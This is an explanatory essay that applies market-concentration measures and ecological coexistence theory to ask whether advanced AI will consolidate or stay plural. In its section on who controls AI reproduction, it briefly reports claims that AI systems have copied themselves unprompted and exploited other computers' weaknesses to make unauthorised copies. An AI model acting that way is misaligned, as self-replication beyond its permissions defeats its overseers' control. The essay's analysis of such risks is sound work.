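# Will advanced AI converge on a few dominant systems or remain plural?

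## What counts as one system or many

Most advanced AI today is built on foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data (text, images, code) and that the developer or its customers then adapt to many uses. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a program that sorts job applications may therefore all run on the same model. Several companies build such models and compete to sell them, and nobody knows whether that will last. AI could converge on a few dominant systems, perhaps on one, or it could stay plural, with many systems from many makers. Economists have long asked the same question about industries, and ecologists have long asked it about species that live off the same resources.

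If most systems share a flaw, it can cause harm in many places at once, and a model that checks another may miss the errors they share. If one system or its controller has more power than everyone else, nobody else can correct its mistakes. If there are several powerful rivals, they may cut corners to stay ahead of each other or come into open conflict.

Whether AI is one thing or many depends on what one counts. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a roughly 90-year-old question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Two accurate descriptions of the work count different things. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 autonomous agents (programs that each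 carry out a many-step task with little supervision), all running on one model unavailable to the public.

### From chips to running copies

An AI product depends on several layers of suppliers, and the number of competitors differs from layer to layer. At the bottom are the specialised chips that train and run the models. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Nvidia accounted for about half of the 20 million or so AI chips that the five biggest designers had sold by late 2025. Nvidia's chips are more powerful than average, so they made up over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and the most complex machines in the production chain come from one Dutch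 company, ASML. Chip design therefore has one large company and several smaller rivals, while manufacturing has almost no competition.

Cloud providers rent out the computers that hold such chips. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates by the firm Synergy Research Group that Amazon received 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, with many smaller sellers below 5% each. The top five sellers together received 69%. Ownership of AI chips is about as concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The two groups of five are not the same, since Meta owns a great many chips but is not among the cloud sellers that Haranas lists.

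Developers, the companies that train the models, are more evenly matched. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Some of these companies operate at several layers. Google designs chips, sells cloud services and trains models, so its growth or decline would affect the counts for all three layers.

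Discussions of competition in AI usually cover only the developers with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. The number of such developers depends on how "frontier" is defined. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that many of the language models on the market exceed that threshold. More models pass a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, while a relative definition, like the one above, keeps the group small almost by definition.

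The next level down from companies is the model. A base model is the product of the long first stage of training, before anyone has tuned it for a particular purpose. Further training can turn one base model into any number of derived models. Outsiders can do this too if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). A base model and all the models derived from it form a lineage.

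Some models derive from more than one source, which makes them hard to count by lineage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside its reasoning model R1. It made them by distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek took four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from Meta's Llama series, and trained them on text that R1 had written. A count by lineage follows the parameters, so it would put the six models under Alibaba and Meta and leave out R1's influence.

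A common ancestor does not make models interchangeable. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) studied what happens when language models are trained on text generated by language models, which tends to degrade them over time. They trained identical copies of one small pre-trained model on different slices of the same Wikipedia text, then pooled the copies' output as training data for the next round. They compared 1, 2, 4 and 16 copies, keeping the total amount of data the same, and measured how well the models predicted real text they had not seen. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but four models did best on average over ten rounds.

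By lineage, every one of those populations counts as one, and yet splitting it in four changed the result. (The models in the main experiment had about 125 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than current ones probably have. The advantage of diversity grew when Hodel and West moved up to 350 million, but that is still a long way from the frontier.)

Finally, a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once and give each its own task, instructions and tools. OpenAI's 10,000 agents were many in that they could try different approaches in parallel, but they were one in anything that depends on the model's parameters. A blind spot in the model would have been present in all of them. Several rival companies were developing frontier models at the same time, so the field was plural at the level of developers even though this project used only one model.

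### Putting a number on concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. Competition authorities commonly measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist's 100% share gives an HHI of 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms has an HHI near 0. Because the index squares each firm's share, large shares count far more than small ones. A firm with 40% of the market adds 1,600 to the index, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

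An HHI of, say, 2,000 means little to most people, but it converts into something more intuitive. If N firms are the same size, each has 100/N per cent of the market, and the HHI is N × (100/N)², or 10,000/N. Turned around, this gives the effective number, the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the observed concentration:

effective number = 10,000 / HHI

Suppose five firms sell AI assistants and each has 20% of the market. The HHI by firm is 5 × 20² = 2,000, and the effective number is five. If all five adapted their assistants from the same open-weight base model, one lineage has 100% of the market, so the HHI by lineage is 10,000 and the effective number is one. If instead three firms adapted one base model and two adapted another, the lineages have 60% and 40%, the HHI by lineage is 5,200, and the effective number is about 1.9. A customer who buys from three of the five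 firms to avoid depending on any one could still end up with a single lineage.

Other formulas for an effective number exist, and they give different answers once shares are unequal. Hodel and West use one from ecology, the Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ w ln w)

where w is the share of each model as a fraction of 1. For five equal shares this also comes to five. Give one firm 60% and the other four 10% each, and the effective number from the HHI is 2.5, while the Hill-Shannon figure is about 3.4, because small competitors count for more in it.

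Both formulas have an important limitation when applied to AI. They take the list of competitors as given and treat every entry as wholly distinct, so two lineages from unrelated companies count as two even if they give the same answer to every question.

### Suppliers, behaviour and power

How many suppliers survive, how much their systems differ in behaviour, and whether any one of them holds decisive power are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Almost any combination of answers is possible. Market shares are evidence about the number of suppliers but only weak evidence about variety in behaviour, since five sellers may offer near-copies and one seller could in principle offer several quite different models.

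Sameness of behaviour is usually called monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region planted with one variety. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, define algorithmic monoculture by its cause, as the use of the same algorithm to make all the decisions of a certain type, such as who gets a loan. They think the critics have overstated the dangers and that a quick analogy with agriculture proves little. Much of the work on language models instead defines monoculture by its outcome, as unusually frequent agreement between models. The outcome seems the better guide for questions of safety, so monoculture here means a state in which most deployed systems behave alike, whoever supplies them. This can happen because systems share an algorithm, but it might also happen because rival companies train separate models on much the same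 data.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses the "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that when different organisations use the same foundation model, or models trained on the same data, the same people are more likely to lose out with all of them. The paper also cites research which found that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about individuals. Accuracy alone therefore does not make models agree, though standard training often fails to produce the available variety.

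*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any judgment about whether models agree too much depends on the baseline chosen for how often independent models would agree, and on which models and questions are studied. In a hypothetical example of how the baseline matters, two models each answer 80% of a test correctly. If each had an 80% chance on every question, independently of the other, both would be right on 64% of the questions. But if both always get the easy half right, and each independently has a 60% chance on every question in the hard half, each still scores 80% while both are right on 68%. An analyst who ignores difficulty would find more agreement than chance predicts, but the excess disappears once the baseline accounts for difficulty.

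Shared suppliers and shared behaviour create different risks. Hacker and colleagues distinguish single-model risk, where one model underlies hundreds of applications and its failure spreads to all of them, from multi-model risk, where several models fail together because, for instance, their developers used similar data or designs. Breaking up a dominant supplier would reduce single-model risk but might not reduce multi-model risk.

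A future is unipolar if one AI system or controller holds decisive power (the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton) and multipolar if several do. Some cases are mixed, such as a world where a handful of governments each run a national AI project. Market share is a poor measure of power. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was not for sale, so its share of revenue would have been zero even though it solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A company with a near-monopoly can also lack decisive power. TSMC makes almost all leading-edge AI chips, but it depends on ASML for machines and on other firms for designs, and governments can restrict where the chips go, as the United States has done with exports to China. A world with dozens of profitable AI companies and dozens of different models would still be unipolar if one government controlled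 them all.

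## What ecology says about when competitors coexist

*Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication* (Hawlena, 2022) defines coexistence as the long-term persistence of different species, each of which can recover after falling to low numbers. Recovery matters because two competitors can live side by side for years while one slowly dies out. Ecologists have studied what allows a rare species to recover for about a century, and much of their answer can be written as a short formula.

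### Gause's experiment and Hardin's principle

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause described the best-known experiment on competition in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, in small glass tubes. Some tubes started with 20 individuals of one species and others with 20 of each. Every day he replaced the liquid with fresh liquid containing a fixed dose of bacteria. He also removed a tenth of the contents each day, counted the animals in it, and destroyed the sample. The experiment ran for 25 days.

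Each species did well alone. In the mixed tubes, both grew for about eight days, until they were eating all the food, and then *P. aurelia* began to gain at the expense of *P. caudatum*. In further experiments under these conditions, one species always displaced the other completely.

Gause got cleaner results from a second version of the experiment, with less food and a more suitable liquid. He measured the total volume of each species, because *P. caudatum* is more than twice the size of *P. aurelia*. Grown alone on the same food, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64, so one unit of *P. caudatum* needed as much food as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*. On the fifth day the mixed tubes held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. That is equivalent to 65 + 25 × 1.64 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly the 105 that the food could support.

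From then on, the daily sampling determined which species won. Each removal freed a little food, and *P. aurelia* took more than its share because it multiplied faster (its maximum growth rate was 1.12 per day, against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*). But it was not the better competitor in all conditions. The bacteria in these tubes produced wastes that held *P. caudatum* back. Gause and two colleagues later found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster without those bacteria and that *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better.

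Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the general rule of competitive exclusion as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." The rule applies to two populations that live in the same place, occupy the same niche (meaning they make their living in the same way) and do not interbreed. If one multiplies even slightly faster, it eventually replaces the other. Hardin thought that one would always multiply faster, since no two real processes are ever precisely equal.

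To show how little the size of the difference matters, he imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half, in proportion to what each holds. The second depositor ends up with everything, but starting from equal balances, would need about 47,000 years to hold 99% of the money.

Hardin also held that no experiment could refute the principle, because if two species coexist, a believer concludes that their niches must differ in some way nobody has noticed. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, which scientists can test only as part of a whole system of laws because gravity acts on every object. Cole replied in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960) that there was little reason to believe the principle as usually stated, and that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect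 important evidence.

Cole had a point, because the same experiments have been cited both for and against the principle. Thomas Park spent more than a decade keeping two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. Hardin counted the results in favour of the principle because one species always died out, though not always the same one. Kang, Niu and Wang (2024), in *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, count them against it because two species lasted more than two years on the same flour. The two accounts are compatible if exclusion takes years, but then a short experiment cannot distinguish coexistence from slow exclusion.

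The principle also assumes that competition limits the populations. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, observed that the physical environment often overrides competition in the harshest parts of the Arctic, where related plants with extremely similar needs frequently grow together.

### Growing when rare

"Complete" competitors are an extreme case. To deal with partial ones, ecologists use a model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s. For two species with population sizes N₁ and N₂, it is:

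dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Here r is a species' maximum growth rate and K is its carrying capacity, the population size at which it settles when alone. The coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one more individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one more individual of species 1. If α₁₂ is 0.5, adding two individuals of species 2 slows species 1 as much as adding one of its own.

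Suppose species 2 has the place to itself, so that N₂ = K₂, and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. Because N₁ is close to zero, the growth rate per individual of species 1 is r₁(1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁). This is positive only if α₁₂ < K₁/K₂. Swapping the roles gives α₂₁ < K₂/K₁ for species 2. Stable coexistence requires both, which combine into one condition:

α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ < 1/α₂₁

If only one of two competing species can grow when rare, it excludes the other whatever their starting numbers. If neither can, whichever establishes itself first keeps the other out.

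The condition does not include maximum growth rates, but they affected the carrying capacities in Gause's experiment, which the faster-growing species won. His daily sampling removed both species at the same rate, and this lowered both carrying capacities, but that of the slower-growing species more. In the model, a steady loss of 10% a day lowers the carrying capacity of *P. aurelia* by 9%, from 105 to about 96 units, and that of *P. caudatum* by 13%, from 64 to about 56.

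### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote the condition so that it separates how similar two competitors are from how unequal they are. Multiplying every term by √(α₂₁/α₁₂) gives:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

where ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁) and κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂).

The first quantity, ρ, is niche overlap, the degree to which the two species depend on the same resources. It is 0 if they do not affect each other and 1 if they depend on exactly the same resources. The second, κ₁/κ₂, is the fitness ratio, the average competitive ability of one species divided by that of the other. *Species coexistence in a changing world* (Valladares, Bastias and colleagues, 2015) points out that "fitness" here means competitive ability and does not have its evolutionary meaning.

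At ρ = 0.8, the fitness ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25, so the stronger species can be up to 25% fitter without driving the other out. At ρ = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 2, so a species can survive against a competitor nearly twice as fit. At ρ = 0.95, a species that is 6% fitter drives the other out.

Species can coexist in very unequal numbers. Suppose two species have carrying capacities of 100 and 85, and both competition coefficients are 0.8. Their fitness ratio is 100/85, or about 1.18, which is within the range that allows coexistence. The model settles at about 89 individuals of the first species and 14 of the second. If the second species' carrying capacity drops to 80, it disappears. With the original carrying capacities and both coefficients at 0.5, the populations settle at about 77 and 47.

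Gause's two species sit at the other extreme. His coefficients were 1.64 and 0.61, which multiply to almost exactly 1, so ρ = 1 and only a fitness ratio of exactly 1 would do. With the daily losses, the ratio comes to about 1.04 in favour of *P. aurelia*. (Gause calculated both coefficients on the assumption that the species ate the same food, so complete overlap was an input to the calculation and not a discovery.)

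Two kinds of mechanism can therefore help a weaker competitor survive. Stabilising mechanisms reduce the overlap, which widens the permitted range of fitness ratios, and equalising mechanisms bring the ratio closer to 1. Equalising mechanisms are not enough on their own when overlap is complete, because the range then has no width and any difference in fitness excludes the weaker competitor.

Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, warn that ecologists often use this division too freely. They say some ecologists wrongly cite Chesson as proof that arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably. In the formulas above, changing a single α changes both quantities, so a real change in the environment rarely affects just one of them. The theory also works best with a single limiting factor and usually doesn't work for communities with many species.

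### Counting what limits growth

Another rule is that two species living on the same single food can both hold steady only if they break even at the same food level. Suppose one breaks even at 3 units per litre and the other at 4. The first keeps multiplying until the food falls to 3 units, which is too little to sustain the second.

In the 1960s Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins extended this argument to any number of species. As Kang and colleagues explain, a steady state must satisfy one break-even equation for each species, and the unknowns are the levels of the resources. Three species living on two resources give three equations with two unknowns, which normally have no solution, so the number of coexisting species normally cannot exceed the number of resources. The Lotka–Volterra model gives the same answer for two species that share a single resource, because deriving its coefficients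 from that resource always makes the overlap equal to 1.

Barabás and colleagues define a limiting factor as any variable that affects population growth and itself depends on how abundant the species are. Food, predators and hiding places can all be limiting factors. Temperature usually is not, because the species do not change it by becoming more numerous. As a general rule, stable coexistence needs at least as many limiting factors as species.

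Having as many resources as species does not guarantee that the species will coexist. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) gives two further conditions for two species that share two resources. The balance of supply must fall within a certain range, because a large surplus of one resource leaves the species competing only for the other. Each species must also have a relatively larger effect on the resource that matters more for its own growth, so that it limits itself more than it limits its competitor.

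Scientific American's *Who Will Win?* describes experiments in which green algae compete with diatoms, algae with silica shells. The green algae drive out the diatoms when silicon is scarce, the diatoms win when phosphorus is scarce, and both do well when both nutrients are scarce.

The wider record is also good, though scattered. Hawlena describes a review in which only 8 of 13 valid studies supported a leading theory of this kind. The review missed 43 studies of microbes and aquatic life because they did not cite the ecologist most associated with the theory. Of those 43, 41 supported it.

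### The paradox of the plankton

The competitive exclusion principle seems to fail for phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic organisms that live by photosynthesis. The principle would predict one species in a small volume of lake or ocean water, yet tens can live there. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species could coexist when they all need light and much the same nutrients, and turbulence keeps mixing them together. Nutrients run so short in summer that competition should be intense.

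Hutchinson's own answer was that the environment changes before any plankton species can exclude the others. He compared the time one species needs to exclude another with the time it takes the environment to change. In a laboratory, one microbe species can exclude another before conditions change. Birds and mammals live through many seasons, so the outcome of their competition depends on average conditions over the whole seasonal cycle. Plankton breed over days or weeks, so a species that is displacing its competitors in spring may be at a disadvantage by summer.

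He also saw a problem with this. If nothing more were going on, rare species should keep dying out by chance. But sediments from a Connecticut pond show the same main diatom species persisting for centuries or millennia, so something must help species recover when they become rare. Ecologists have since proposed many such mechanisms, most of which reduce overlap or add limiting factors.

The most familiar way competitors coexist is resource partitioning, in which they concentrate on different resources. *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure from Macmillan, shows an example from Gause's test tubes. *Paramecium caudatum* died out alongside *P. aurelia* but survived alongside *P. bursaria*. *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast, while the other two fed mainly on floating bacteria.

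Competitors can create resources for each other. Some phytoplankton need vitamins that other species release into the water. Hutchinson argued that an efficient species that needs a vitamin could coexist stably with a less efficient species that makes it, because the efficient one could not survive without the other.

**Changing conditions and the storage effect.** Environmental variation can help competitors coexist through the storage effect, which Chesson and Robert Warner described in 1981. The effect lets a species keep its gains from good years and lose little in bad ones. Variation alone is not enough, because if one species does better on average, good and bad years may only delay the loss of its competitors.

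Suppose a forest has two species of tree, one common and one rare, and 10% of the trees die each year. Seedlings of each species fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. In its good years the rare species produces five times as many seedlings per tree as the common one, and in its bad years only a fifth as many. In a good year its population is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and in a bad year by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Over one good and one bad year it grows by about 29%. If all the trees died every year, the factors would be 5 and 0.2, and the rare species would end up where it started.

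The long-lived trees are the "storage". The rare species also needs its good years to differ from the common one's. When conditions suit the common species, its many seedlings mostly compete with each other for a few gaps, so it gains little. When they suit the rare species, it faces little competition from its own kind. Even a rare species with a disadvantage can benefit. If it produced four times as many seedlings in a good year and a sixth as many in a bad one, it would still grow by about 19% over the two years.

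The best-known field evidence is from a Kansas prairie. Kang and colleagues describe an analysis of three decades of records on its three dominant grasses, which found that year-to-year climate variation raised the grasses' growth rates at low density. Such evidence is scarce. Hawlena notes that experiments rarely test both parts of the storage effect: buffering against bad years, and a change in the relationship between environment and competition when a species becomes rare.

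The variation that helps competitors coexist can come from competition itself, not just from the environment. In 1999 the ecologists Jef Huisman and Franjo Weissing used a model to show that competition for several resources can produce endless oscillations or chaos in species' numbers, with many species persisting. A plankton community from the Baltic Sea later behaved chaotically over six years of observation, though this does not prove that chaos maintains diversity in the open sea.

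**Enemies of whatever is common.** Predators and diseases can also protect the rare. Some predators switch to whichever prey is most abundant, and a specialised parasite spreads more easily when its host is common. The result is frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a type depends on how common it is. If success falls as a type becomes more common, each type can recover from rarity. (If it rises instead, the common type tends to take over.)

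Plant ecologists and microbiologists studied this mechanism separately and gave it different names. Microbiologists call it "killing the winner". Under the counting rule, each specialised enemy adds a limiting factor. An enemy that kills indiscriminately does not protect coexistence in this way, as Gause's daily removals show.

**Separation in space.** One species may win in the shade and another in the sun, so both persist in a wood with clearings. In a model with three patches and two resources, a different species can exclude its competitors from each patch, so the whole area holds three species, one more than the number of resources. A weak competitor may also survive by reaching empty patches first, if new ones keep appearing before stronger competitors fill the old ones.

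Plankton are less evenly mixed than one might expect in stirred-up water. Samples from a Californian lake in the 1970s showed marked patchiness among species, and ocean surveys have found different communities at different depths. Hutchinson suggested that many lake species might really live on the bottom near the shore and only visit the open water. That would resolve much of the paradox for lakes, but he did not think it would help with the oceans.

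### The case for no niches at all

Neutral theory, which the ecologist Stephen Hubbell set out most fully in 2001, uses none of these mechanisms. It assumes that every individual has the same chances of reproducing and dying, regardless of its own species or the species around it. In a forest, a random offspring of the surviving trees replaces each tree that dies, so the number of trees of each species rises and falls by chance. This drift eventually eliminates species, while new ones arrive by migration or evolve. In Chesson's terms, overlap is complete and the fitness ratio is exactly 1.

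Neutral theory makes very few assumptions, yet it reproduces some real patterns, such as how many species are common and how many are rare. Its supporters have argued that it should therefore be the default explanation where the data do not clearly favour one based on niches.

Purves and Turnbull (2010), in *Different but equal*, object that neutral theory's central assumption, that species are equally fit, is wildly unlikely. Species in real communities differ in almost every measured trait, including growth, lifespan and seed size, and these differences would have to cancel out exactly. A tree that lives 100 years and makes 1,000 seeds a year produces 100,000 in its lifetime. To match it, a tree that lives 200 years must make 500 a year. If it makes 510, it has a 2% advantage. With that advantage in every generation, a species would go from half the community to 99% of it in about 230 generations.

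Trade-offs of this kind make species more equal, but Purves and Turnbull see no reason why they should be perfect. This objection seems strong against neutral theory as an explanation of lasting diversity, but weaker against its use as a baseline for comparison, which Purves and Turnbull accept. They also allow that species with similar traits may drift in abundance relative to each other within a community where niches otherwise maintain coexistence.

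### A field test with ten plants

If niche and fitness differences are real properties of species, they should predict something besides the outcome of the model used to calculate them. Godoy, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An excess of niche differences maximizes ecosystem functioning*, using ten annual plant species in a Mediterranean grassland. They grew the plants in competition and fitted a population model to the results to calculate the niche and fitness differences between each pair of species. They also planted mixtures of three to ten species and measured how much plant matter each mixture produced. They ran both experiments under ordinary conditions and under drought.

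For each pair, they calculated how far the niche difference exceeded the minimum needed to offset the fitness difference. Pairs with a larger excess, which the theory predicts will coexist more stably, produced more plant matter. The correlation was 0.40 under ordinary conditions and 0.46 under drought, both statistically significant. As Chesson's condition would suggest, the correlations were weaker when each difference was considered alone. They were 0.15 and 0.21 for niche differences and −0.23 and −0.28 for fitness differences, none of them significant.

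The correlations are moderate, and the result did not extend to every outcome. A larger excess went with faster decay of dead leaves under drought but not under ordinary conditions, and it did not predict soil nutrients under either. Godoy and colleagues estimated each pair's output statistically from the larger mixtures and inferred from the fitted model which pairs would coexist. They did not measure whether those pairs would persist together for many generations.

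## How far the ecological theory carries over to AI

AI has rough counterparts for most of the terms in the ecological theory. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AI lineages as multiplying when people deploy or distil them, changing when developers train them further, and competing for computing power, capital and attention. Some of these counterparts match the ecological terms closely, but others differ in the respects that determine whether competitors coexist.

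### What plays each part

A lineage of AI models is the natural counterpart of a species, because it consists of a common ancestor and its descendants. But customers and investors mostly choose between companies, and a company can outlive its lineages. If it replaces a model with a successor trained from scratch, the old lineage dies out, but the company may keep all its customers. It is therefore better to count companies when asking how many suppliers will survive, and to trace lineages when asking which systems share inherited flaws.

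In ecology, a limiting resource is one that competitors use up. Computing power qualifies, because chip time used for one model is unavailable to another, and so does customers' spending. Users qualify only partly, because one person can use several assistants. Public text isn't limiting, because any number of developers can train on the same web page. Stable coexistence generally needs at least as many limiting factors as competitors, so the number of limiting resources affects how many competitors to expect. Chips, staff and private data may act as a single resource, because money buys all three.

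The supply of computing power also grows, whereas Gause gave his *Paramecium* the same dose of food every day. In a growing market, a company can lose share every year while its sales rise, so exclusion could go unnoticed until growth slowed.

A model reproduces when someone runs more copies of it or builds a successor from it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) accordingly defines an AI program's fitness as how much computing power people allocate to its descendants. This is closer to farming than to life in the wild. In the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses a distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AIs reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs spread in open environments without human control. Boudry thinks AI is further from the ecosystem scenario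 than the scientists who drew the distinction suggest.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) disagree, pointing out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for a measurable standard that regulators can use to decide when a system is evolvable enough to need controls. For now, human choice largely determines which models spread, and people can preserve variety on purpose. For example, a government or large customer that wants a second supplier can pay to keep one going.

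Inheritance probably carries over least well. Organisms pass on their genes with small, random changes. A model's descendant may be an exact copy or a slightly retrained version, and Harris expects that AIs that design their own successors may produce ones with little in common with their parents in a single generation. Evolving AIs could also pass on acquired traits and improve by design, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

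Traits also cross between lineages. Developers can merge two models by averaging their parameters, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares this to sexual reproduction. In its experiments, language models made by merging specialists outperformed each of their parents. Merging failed when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had merely drifted apart. Distillation trains one model on another's output alone, so it doesn't need compatible parameters.

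Hardin's exclusion rule assumes that the competitors do not interbreed. If a lagging company can distil the leader's model, its disadvantage shrinks and the fitness ratio moves closer to 1. Its product also becomes more like the leader's, which increases niche overlap. The likely result is several sellers with similar models that differ only slightly in quality. Rivals would survive longer, but their coexistence would not become stable.

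Extinction is less final for a model than for a species, because a developer can stop running a model, keep its parameters and bring it back years later. Gilestro compares stored models to seeds lying dormant in soil. In every run of a six-generation test, merging a model with its own stored ancestor worked better than merging it with a contemporary. Lo and Zhao add that copies with the same parameters and infrastructure can all fail at once, and that the lineage's recovery then depends largely on whether people choose to restore it.

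### Whether breadth has a price

Most forms of coexistence through specialisation require a trade-off. If diatoms outcompeted green algae whichever nutrient was scarce, the difference between the nutrients would not prevent the algae from dying out.

Suppose some customers want help with law and others with medicine, and a specialist model scores 90 in its own field. If a general-purpose model scores 85 in both fields and costs the same, the specialists keep their customers. If it scores 92 in both, it wins all the customers. Customers' needs are equally varied in both cases, but breadth lowers the general model's performance below the specialists' only in the first.

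Generality may put an AI model at some disadvantage. A model of a given size and training budget has to spread both over everything it learns. Larger models also cost more to run, so a small model that does one job adequately can undercut a large one. But a developer can often increase the budget instead of dividing it, and training for one field may improve performance in another. A general model can also get specialist knowledge from documents or software tools as needed.

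Even if general models have a real disadvantage against specialized ones, that may preserve a variety of models without preserving rival companies. One developer can sell a large general model, a cheap small one and a version for lawyers, whereas a species can't split into three specialists whenever a competitor finds a niche.

### Speed, changes of leader and outside money

Exclusion can happen much faster among AI models than among species because models are easy to copy. A tree species with a 2% advantage in each generation needs about 230 generations to go from half of a forest to 99% of it, or 11,500 years if a generation lasts 50 years. With the same advantage in each round of replacement, a model would make the same gain in about 19 years if a round took a month, or in less than eight months if it took a day.

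Copying an AI system's files is easy, but each working copy needs chips and each sale needs a customer willing to switch. How fast one system can displace its competitors therefore depends on how quickly chips and customers move. That speed doesn't determine which systems can coexist. If each competitor can recover when rare, faster growth only brings them to their stable shares sooner.

Harris reaches a related result about exact copying by representing possible AI programs as a branching tree, in which each program designs its successors and people decide how much computing power those successors get. Average fitness need not rise, because a line of programs could keep designing worse and worse successors. But Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest value of any reachable program if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing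 a line of descendants just like itself.

That result is weaker than a proof that one AI wins, because several different programs could share the highest fitness. More importantly, a program's fitness in the model does not depend on how common it is or on which other programs exist, so the model leaves out what allows rare competitors to recover in nature.

Hutchinson argued that many species of plankton coexist because conditions change before any one species can finish excluding the rest. AI companies may coexist for a similar reason if they keep overtaking each other. Suppose two companies take turns having the better model, for six months each, and customers who reconsider always choose the current leader. If 5% of customers reconsider each month, each company's share eventually swings between about 42% and 58%. If half of them reconsider each month, it swings between 1.5% and 98.5%,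 and the company that is behind may run out of money before it leads again.

Customers who are slow to switch have the same role as long-lived trees in the storage effect, because they let a company keep most of what it gained in its good months. Rapid change alone is therefore not enough to preserve competitors, and it can endanger them when customers leave quickly. The example also assumes that each company will get another turn in the lead, which may not happen if leading brings in the money needed to build the next leading model.

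Outside funding resembles immigration, which can maintain a population in a place where it would otherwise die out. Suppose that each year a company loses 20% of its customers and uses investors' money to attract a million new ones with discounts. It settles at five million customers, where losses equal gains. If the money stops and no new customers join, about half a million will be left after ten years.

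Counting companies is therefore a poor way to judge whether they can all last. Park's flour beetles lived together for years before one species died out, and a patient investor, a government or a profitable parent company could keep a losing developer going for just as long. Investment differs from immigration, though, because investors usually expect a return and may all leave at once if they stop expecting one.

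### An ecological argument for many AIs

One argument for expecting many AIs starts from the diversity of life. Bacteria and plankton compete about as intensely as anything can, yet no single species has replaced all the others. On this argument, diversity persists because growth brings diminishing returns, organisms have finite resources, the presence of one species creates openings for others, and success attracts enemies. If these reasons also apply to AI, fierce competition should produce variety.

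Diminishing returns depend least on trade-offs, but they also do the least to help competitors coexist. If each doubling of a model's training budget brings a smaller improvement, rivals can stay close to the leader while spending much less. But this mechanism is only equalising, which means it narrows the gap between competitors without protecting the weaker one when it becomes rare.

An animal has limited energy, so the more it spends on armour, the less it has for speed. No animal can therefore be best at everything, and specialists survive. This argument assumes that breadth reduces performance at each task by enough to outweigh the leader's other advantages. That assumption is safe for biological organisms but disputed for AI.

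The third reason is niche construction, in which organisms change their environment in ways that create niches for others, as phytoplankton do when they release vitamins. A widely used AI model likewise creates work for programs that check its answers or connect it to other software. Other companies benefit only if the leading company cannot do that work equally well itself, which again requires a trade-off, or if a customer insists on an independent checker.

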